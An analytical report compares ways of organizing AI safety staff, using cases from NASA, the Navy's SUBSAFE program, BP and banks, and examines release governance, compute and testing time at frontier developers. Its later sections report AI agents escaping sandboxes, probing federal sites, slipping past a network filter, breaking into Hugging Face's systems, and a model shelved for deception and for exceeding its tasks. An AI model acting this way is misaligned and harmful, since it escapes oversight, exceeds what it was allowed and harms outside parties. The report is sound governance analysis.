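An engineer can work within a training team, report to a safety director outside it and earn a bonus that depends on launch dates. Staff can also have the authority to stop work without being independent. On the aircraft carriers that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied, even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior.

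Efforts to make safety staff independent can overlook pay. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed the management of the employees who did certification work for the FAA. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that managers had fewer chances to interfere with these employees, but could still retaliate through the employees' salaries and layoff rankings.

### NASA's independent technical authority

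The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia proposed an unusually thorough form of independence. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and it had granted waivers (formal permissions to depart from a requirement) for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The program that granted them also had to meet the launch schedule.

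The board wanted to move this power to an independent technical authority. Its engineers would set technical standards, and only they could waive them. They would also analyze hazards across the whole vehicle, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before Challenger, the group that had accepted earlier booster damage also judged each new case, so having a separate group judge them might have interrupted the drift that Vaughan described.

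NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to be responsible for the standards in particular fields. By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced this arrangement with one that NASA still broadly uses. A project's chief engineer and safety lead work alongside the project manager, but they belong to separate engineering and safety organizations, and the project doesn't control their funding. If they disagree with the project manager, the dispute can go up both chains to the administrator. NASA kept separate reporting lines and funding but gave up the idea of a single outside body with sole power over waivers.

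The new system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. O'Connor had resigned from the shuttle program ten years earlier. Griffin overruled both men, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. They did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

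Because Scolese and O'Connor were independent, they could take their objection directly to Griffin, but they could not veto his decision. Griffin heard them out and took personal responsibility for accepting the risk. That was still an improvement on the night before the Challenger launch, when people at other sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

The shuttle's later record is weak evidence for the reform. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But at the program's overall rate of two losses in 135 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 72 percent. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

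### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has a longer record with its SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines can keep water out and can surface if they start to flood. The Navy began it in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE does not cover every hazard on a submarine, which helps keep its rules strict.

The Navy certifies a submarine only if there is "objective quality evidence" for the critical parts, meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound is not enough. The Navy also divides authority among a program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule; a technical authority, which decides which designs and repairs are acceptable; and a safety and quality group, which checks that everyone has complied. A program manager in a hurry can choose the cheapest option, but only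 from those the technical authority has accepted.

*Reflections on safety* reports that the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the program began. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, and the essay attributes the lack of certification partly to schedule pressure. Nobody has established why the Scorpion sank, so its loss does not show that certification would have saved it.

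The Navy's loss of 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, which admirers of SUBSAFE often cite, makes the program look better than it should, because many of those boats were primitive. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines at sea. One had a battery explosion and another was in a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. The Thresher was therefore the only relevant loss in 18 years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected three or four more such losses by now, and the chance of having none would be about 3 percent.

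One accident is too few to estimate a reliable rate, and shipbuilding has improved for other reasons. But some direct evidence comes from 2005, when the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine still reached the surface, which Navy officials credited to SUBSAFE. SUBSAFE has the best record of any arrangement discussed here, though nobody can separate the effect of its three-way division of authority from the effects of its strict evidence rules or training.

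### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

*Reflections on safety* attributes much of SUBSAFE's success to its culture, including a "questioning attitude" and constant training. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied several industrial disasters, thinks that such a culture depends on structure. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that a company can't train people to put safety first while their managers reward them for something else, and that people's habits will change if the company changes who they report to and what they earn bonuses for.

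BP is his main example. Before 2010 the company was highly decentralized, and its business units had to meet their own cost and output targets. Engineers who judged technical risks generally worked for the managers responsible for those targets. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Workers on the rig had the authority to stop a dangerous job. A pressure test that evening had shown a clear sign of danger, but the people running it explained the result away, and nobody stopped the work.

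BP then created a central safety and operational risk organization. It placed its own experts inside the operating units, but they reported separately to a senior executive and could intervene if they thought an operation was unsafe. BP also centralized the drilling of wells. Hopkins regards these changes as the right kind of response because they gave engineers a career that did not depend on the local manager's budget.

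Shortly before the Macondo blowout, however, BP had begun to separate engineering from drilling operations in the Gulf, roughly the change Hopkins favors. Three days before the explosion, John Guide, who managed the well's operations from shore, complained to his boss that the separation had left him unsure what he could decide, asking, "What is my authority?" An independent reporting line can add confusion while people are still learning how it works, which is an argument for assessing such a change as carefully as any other reorganization.

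BP's serious leaks fell by more than half over the next few years, but the company also sold many sites, including the Texas City refinery, and worked under outside monitors after pleading guilty to crimes over the blowout. Hopkins's claim that structure shapes culture is plausible and fits several accidents, but BP's case alone isn't enough to tell how large the effect is.

Barkett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI developers. They want safety organizations to be insulated from release dates and to have the power to delay or halt a release, without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. They also want staff to record safety objections formally, decision-makers to answer in writing, and objections to be escalated outside the delivery chain. Recording and answering objections in writing would take few resources and does not require a separate department. Having a separate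 department does not rule out the normalization of deviance, since independent reviewers who see the same anomaly every month can also get used to it.

### The case for embedding

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger as a way to involve safety staff earlier in decisions. He also told staff that the faster pace had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before," according to WIRED.

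Timing matters because developers make many of the choices that affect safety long before a release, such as which behavior to reward in training and which tools a model can use. Suppose a training run takes ten weeks, and a flaw in the scoring system teaches the model to hide its mistakes. A safety researcher who reads the scoring code in the first week might fix the flaw in an afternoon. If an independent tester finds it in week eleven, a proper repair could take another ten weeks, and the developer will be tempted to accept a patch. Boeing's reliance on a single sensor would also have been much easier to change during design.

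Embedded staff are also likely to understand the technology better. NASA's reviewers could challenge only what the booster group showed them, and an AI safety department that learns about new training methods from summaries would have the same problem. Barkett and colleagues favor independence but concede that people acquire the expertise to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them.

Independent teams can also be easy to ignore. The Next Web, which was mostly critical of OpenAI's reorganization, acknowledged that warnings sent to a central risk team may be filed but never acted on. It added that many computer security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

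In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analyzed surveys of software teams and found that those needing an outside manager or board to approve changes delivered more slowly and had no fewer failures. Teams that used peer review did better. The data are self-reported and show only a correlation. The failures were also mostly ones that show up quickly and can be reversed, whereas a stolen model can't be recalled, so the finding applies better to everyday engineering than to decisions about catastrophic risk.

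Critics of the OpenAI merger respond that early influence does not give safety staff the leverage to delay a product, The Next Web reports. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentator's newsletter, describes a reporting line from the safety teams to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and from her to Chen. The commentator considers this structure more important than how many safety leaders have left.

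But the safety teams may have come under Chen before July. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, citing a spring report by The Information, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had handed direct oversight of safety to Chen and of security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. If so, the safety teams lost more independence in the spring, when they stopped reporting directly to Altman, than in July. The July merger added a manager, also responsible for research, between Chen and the head of safety systems.

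Glaese previously led alignment work and may argue for caution more effectively than an independent head of safety who is seldom present when decisions are made. But the arrangement also has to work under her successor, who may have spent a whole career releasing models.

Both arrangements have advantages, because safety staff can prevent a problem only if they find it and get someone to act on it. Suppose embedded staff find 80 percent of serious problems but get action on only half of those. Independent staff know less about the system and find only half of the problems, but they get action on 80 percent of the ones they find. Each arrangement then prevents 40 percent of serious problems. A developer with both would prevent 64 percent if the two groups' failures were unrelated. In practice the gain would be smaller, because independent reviewers usually rely on evidence that the embedded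 staff prepare.

### Mixed designs

NASA and BP both ended up with engineers who worked beside a project but had a second reporting line outside it. This arrangement probably works under pressure only if the outside line controls pay and promotion. If the product manager writes the performance review and the safety director gets only a monthly meeting, the engineer in practice answers to the product manager. Even when the outside line has that control, people who share an office and a deadline for years tend to adopt their colleagues' view of what is reasonable. A company can rotate engineers between teams, but then it loses some of the detailed knowledge that justified embedding them.

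Banks commonly use another mixed design called the three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in an influential 2013 paper and revised in 2020. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied it to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the researchers and product managers who create a risk and also manage it. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who set standards and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

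An internal auditor at an AI developer could check, for each of the last ten releases, whether staff finished the required tests before the decision to release, whether anyone changed a pass mark after seeing the results, and whether anyone answered objections. The auditor would not need to repeat a biological weapons test, for example, so this work takes less specialized knowledge than judging the model. It is therefore one of the easier safety functions to make independent.

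Banks' experience with the "three lines of defence" model, which separates business units, risk staff and internal auditors, is not encouraging. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security." The commission found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. At Barings, internal auditors warned in 1994 that Nick Leeson was in charge of both trading in Singapore and the office that recorded the trades. Managers did not separate the two jobs, and the bank collapsed the next year.

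### Who decides on a release today?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises on a release, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the same executive or delegate appoints the group and decides what resources to give the safety work. The group is therefore outside the product teams but not independent of the person who wants the product released. The framework does let the group seek outside expert opinions, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations.

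The board is the main check on that executive. Fortune (2025) describes a four-person panel, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. The framework, however, gives the panel only a right of review and leaves any reversal to the board. Kolter has declined to say whether the panel has ever stopped a release. For Europe, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks.

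Alarms during training follow a different rule. Staff must pause the activity if they can't show in time that an alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not say who prevails if the safety, security and research teams disagree, but the rule as worded favors whoever still has doubts. Such a default can partly substitute for independence, since a researcher who wants to continue must produce evidence rather than rely on rank.

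Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework published in May 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The decision and the evidence go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, the responsible scaling officer. Kaplan has the seniority and knowledge to be heard, but as chief science officer he is also responsible for advancing the research that he may have to stop.

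The authority to stop work is also easier to use when there is a written rule for when to use it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened this commitment in February 2026. An officer who could once have pointed to the rule may now have to persuade colleagues that a pause is wise.

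Anthropic has also tried getting a second opinion from inside the company. In October 2025, it published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, along with a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for holes in Anthropic's safety arguments. That team works for the company too, but outsiders can at least read where it disagreed.

Google DeepMind relies on councils. Google's 2025 safety framework says that when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability, corporate bodies review and approve the response plan. These include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a company-wide compliance council. A council can bring together people from research, law and product, and may be harder for a single executive to pressure. But councils also make it harder for an outsider or a worried employee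 to work out who could have rejected a plan.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line for safety staff | Through Glaese to the chief research officer | Not fully public | Not fully public |
| Who judges the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and the responsible scaling officer | Internal councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | One or more councils |
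| Check from the board | Kolter's committee can review; the board can reverse | Board and trust receive the decision | The councils are not committees of the parent company's board |
| Named safety officer with a formal say in the decision | None | Yes, with a second job in research | None |

None of the three developers has published how it sets the pay of safety staff or who can cut their budget. Technical employees at all three commonly receive company stock, so a tester may gain financially from a successful launch even with a separate reporting line. NASA and Navy engineers had no such stake. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by paying the few people with stop authority mostly in cash, but none of the three is known to do so.

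OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside evaluators, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. They are close to the work because they are on site, but their own employers pay them.

### Which arrangement suits which function?

The evidence makes a stronger case for embedding safety staff when they help to build something, and for keeping them independent when they judge whether it is good enough.

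| Safety function | Arrangement the evidence favors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and building safeguards | Embedded in research | Moderate: early changes are cheaper, and software surveys point the same way |
| Capability and alignment testing | Testers who work beside researchers, with pay and promotion set by a separate safety line | Weak to moderate: NASA and BP both adopted versions of this |
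| Pausing a training run or an agent | Anyone on duty can stop it, and doubt means a pause | Weak to moderate: it works on carriers, but nobody used the power at Macondo |
| Release review | Independent of anyone with a launch target, and based on evidence specified in advance | Moderate: SUBSAFE's record, and the opposite arrangement at Boeing |
| Security and misuse monitoring | A line separate from research and sales | Weak: mostly an argument from conflicts of interest |
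| Incident response | Engineers contain the failure; somebody outside their team investigates it | Weak to moderate: common practice in aviation |

"Moderate" here means that several cases agree and there is a good explanation for why. Nobody has measured how different ways of organizing safety affect results at AI developers, and there are too few developers for a convincing comparison. The SUBSAFE evidence also comes from a field where engineers know what a sound weld looks like, while an independent reviewer of an AI model often has to decide what evidence to require as well as whether it is sufficient.

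On this reading, Chen's argument is a good one for alignment research and much of the testing, but not for release review. OpenAI could answer its critics on release review without undoing the merger. The board's safety committee could appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members and set the group's budget, and the company could require the chief executive to explain to the committee in writing any decision to go against the group's advice.

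## How do deadlines affect the computing power, staff and time given to safety?

Even if safety staff have a sympathetic boss and the authority to stop a release, they need chips for their experiments, colleagues who know how to run the tests, and enough time to finish. Product teams want the same chips and engineers, and the company can't sell the new model during testing.

### What a week of testing costs

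AI developers use their chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. A safety experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for a week delays some of that other work. Buying more chips only partly solves this, because developers already use nearly all they can get. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

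Delay may cost even more than chips. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, each week of extra testing would cost about $130 million in revenue. The loss would be smaller if customers waited and larger if they switched to a rival. By comparison, 100 more testers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year.

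On these figures, a manager would be willing to hire 100 testers to save one week. Production pressure at a rich company therefore threatens testing time more than the testing budget. A developer can spend more on safety every year while giving its testers fewer days, and hiring untrained testers doesn't fully make up for the lost time.

### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), pledging "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on aligning superintelligence. It called the new Superalignment team its main research bet on this problem, but expected many other teams to contribute.

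*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

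Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 chips in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it dissolved the team in May 2024, and it could still keep it through other teams' work, since the four years end in July 2027. But such a vague promise gives an executive little reason to turn down a product team that wants chips this quarter.

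The sources were anonymous, but their accounts matched one another and that of Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, who wrote publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute." Most said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. If the team's access to chips depended on Sutskever's standing, the written pledge must have had little effect on the quarterly budget.

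Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike by describing an approach to safety with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Some of the computing power that the Superalignment team wanted may therefore have gone to other safety work, but the amount is not known.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, safety's share of its computing power would have fallen quickly, because the pledge covered a fixed stock of chips. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's computing capacity for three years, measured by the electricity it uses:

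| Year | OpenAI's capacity | One fifth of the 2023 capacity, as a share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 20 percent |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 6.7 percent |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | 2.1 percent |

The calculation is rough. "Secured" may have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger. But many readers expected far more. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* shortened the wording of the pledge to 20 percent of the company's "compute resources." Read that way, the pledge would have come to 0.38 gigawatts by 2025, compared with 0.04 gigawatts for a fifth of the 2023 capacity.

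As with headcount, a fall in safety's share of total computing power does not prove neglect, because most of the added power may have gone to answering customers' questions. Safety's share of the computing power used for research would be a fairer measure.

### What share goes to safety now?

No frontier AI developer appears to publish the share of its computing power or staff that goes to safety. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and related problems. Outsiders can't tell how far any company is from that goal.

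The closest current figure covers one safety function at OpenAI, the automated monitoring of its models during training and testing. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the July 2026 incident. Simple detectors check all the text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive investigators. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If those models used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 5 percent of the company's total.

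This commitment is stronger than the 2023 pledge in one respect, because monitoring grows in proportion to the work being monitored. But it also gives a research team in a hurry a reason to want exemptions, since the chips freed from monitoring would let the team run its experiment on a fifth more computing power.

Developers have also moved staff and computing power to safety when they were worried. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources to safety that August. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its own models broke into outside systems during tests. That is about 3 percent of Anthropic's employees. If the report is right, those teams gained staff quickly, though the product engineers would need time to learn safety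 work.

### How much time do testers get?

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that a week had been enough time to complete the tests, but that rushing them was not the best approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

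The Wall Street Journal reported that September that safety staff had worked 20-hour days on GPT-4o without time to double-check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published report on the model rated its persuasion risk as medium, which the company's rules allowed. The Journal's account is unusual because it identifies a possible error in rushed testing, whereas most reports of short testing show only that people had less time.

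The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers less time than before, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Sources also objected that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released.

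OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also tested o3 before its release and said it had done so in a relatively short time.

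Automation may reasonably explain part of the change, because software can run tests in a day that might take a group of testers months by hand. But some work still depends on people, such as reading odd results and trying attacks that nobody has written down. For example, a thorough assessment might take 60 days, with 45 for work that software can take over and 15 for work that needs experts. If automation makes the first part 50 times faster, the whole assessment takes about 16 days. A company that allows only 5 days leaves the experts about 4, so it must cut their work by nearly three quarters or find more experts who can work at the same time.

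A long schedule doesn't guarantee good testing. GPT-4 had six months of testing, yet board members found some of its internal safety reviews incomplete, according to daily.dev's summary of the New Yorker investigation. A minor update to a model that testers already know well may need much less time than a new model. Expert hours spent testing each model would therefore be more informative than days, but developers do not routinely publish either.

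Releases have since sped up further. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI's pace as "breakneck." The company launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If one group of experts tested the four models in turn and kept pace with the launches, it would have about two weeks for each.

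### When safety delayed a model

OpenAI also made four decisions in August and September 2026 that put safety ahead of speed:

| Made public | What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| August 18 | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until further notice | The July incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in research |
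| September 25 | Training of its latest models | Agents had again acted beyond their instructions |
| September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task |

The August 7 decision had the clearest criterion. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early results could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, but did not say that it had. Uncertainty was therefore treated as a reason for caution, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch.

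Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first frontier AI developer to commit to slowing its own model because of cyber risk. Altman still wanted to release Astra soon. He says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) that OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely," but "hopefully not too long." OpenAI released the model in September.

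In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI wrote of the slowdown's "great cost and delays" to its research, with many experiments halted until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The halt affected safety research too, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment experiments first. Giving safety priority when engineering time was scarce is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a general statement that safety matters.

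Outside experts were cautious about what the pause had achieved. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident, which made the new measures difficult to judge. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR.AI, says the measures were probably enough for current agents if OpenAI implemented them well. Brianna Rosen, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that pacing gains time but not safety.

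OpenAI seems to have used at least some of the time well. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Engineers under pressure to restart training within days might not have looked for these flaws.

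*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause in training was its second in three months. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. According to 北京商报, the specific trigger was an agent that got past a network filter during a test on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one, losing the resources the old run had already used.

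Three days after that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for instructions. OpenAI's formal release thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, so this decision rested on a separate alignment standard, which has no known numerical pass mark.

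It is also unclear who made the four decisions, though OpenAI's framework gives the final say to the chief executive or a delegate. Jain explained the September cancellation, but she may not have had the authority to order it.

Conditions favored caution when OpenAI shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the July incident had become a public relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions. The company also already had Astra on sale. Customers have little use for an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so shelving the model made commercial sense as well. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned October launch because of a test result, which is the opposite of what employees described with GPT-4o.

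### Pressure from rivals

OpenAI anticipated this pressure in its 2018 charter, warning of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. According to an investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, found that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft would let Microsoft block any merger. He considered this a betrayal of the charter. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm it to him. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

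In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its commitment to pause. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe," Axios reports. The argument has some merit, because a careful company that falls behind loses influence over how others behave. But every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

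OpenAI's pauses offer a small test of how much caution sets a developer back. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime." OpenAI paused training twice that quarter, yet Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others. A pause of a few weeks evidently need not ruin a developer, but the full effect may take longer to appear because customers in September were using models trained months earlier.

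### Pressure from shareholders

Publicly traded companies have to report their results every quarter, so a month's delay to a launch can make a quarter's results disappointing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that pressure to meet earnings forecasts can affect safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), by Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel, found higher rates of injury and illness at American workplaces whose owners just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at those whose owners missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts also tended to have heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The study covers injuries to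 employees, which are common enough to count, and AI developers might respond differently. But unlike inquiries into single disasters, it compares many companies.

Anthropic promises investors in its filing that it will balance safety and profit. As a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law lets only stockholders with large enough holdings sue over this duty, so members of the public harmed by a rushed release could not sue to enforce it.

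The filing also describes protections against impatient investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and argues that the filing understates the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

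OpenAI used to tell investors that its mission took precedence over profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, on terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general. In decisions about safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance its mission with stockholders' financial interests.

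Such rules bind directors, but many important decisions are too small to reach them. A board is unlikely to vote on whether testers get two weeks or three, or whether a safety team gets extra chips mid-quarter. Managers make those choices, and they are influenced by what the company's leaders emphasize. The Next Web reports that Altman, before an expected share sale, told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. He is not reported to have meant safety work, but a manager deciding which experiments get chips could easily interpret it that way.

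## What role did organization play in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier. Whether this was an organizational accident depends largely on who at the company knew about those signs and who could have stopped the tests.

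Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. In August it published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both deal mainly with the technology. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how its staff had responded, but it does not appear to have published that review.

### What staff knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
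|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No wider response is known |
| June 27 | A security alert led on-call staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal service | Advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of that service | Took it offline and closed the known flaw |
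| July 7 | Repairs were in place | Resumed the tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity involving credentials | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Evidence connected the activity to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

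By July 5, at least two groups of employees had seen part of the problem. In May, one team noticed the messages and the internet access. In June, on-call staff worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant.

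Those leaders therefore had little reason to suspect anything beyond compromised software. Their staff repaired it, removed the exposed credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had unauthorized internet access again. The break-in at Hugging Face took place mainly between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI learned of its involvement about a week later.

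OpenAI has not named the team that saw the behavior in May or said whether its members told anyone else. They may have reported it to a manager who did nothing, which would be a failure of management, or they may have thought it too minor to report, which would be a failure of training.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In its shorter account, the company concedes an organizational failure, writing that the signals "should have" triggered one and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

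### Which patterns from earlier accidents fit?

The closest match is a warning that stayed with the people who first received it. BAE's engineers, for example, knew how many Nimrod hazards they had left open, but the ministry did not. But at OpenAI, the on-call staff of June 27 presumably worked for, or alongside, the leaders who handled the July 5 response, so some of the information may have been lost between shifts or levels of management as well as between departments. Moving teams closer together would not necessarily fix that, but requiring responders to check a shared record of earlier alerts before restarting a test might.

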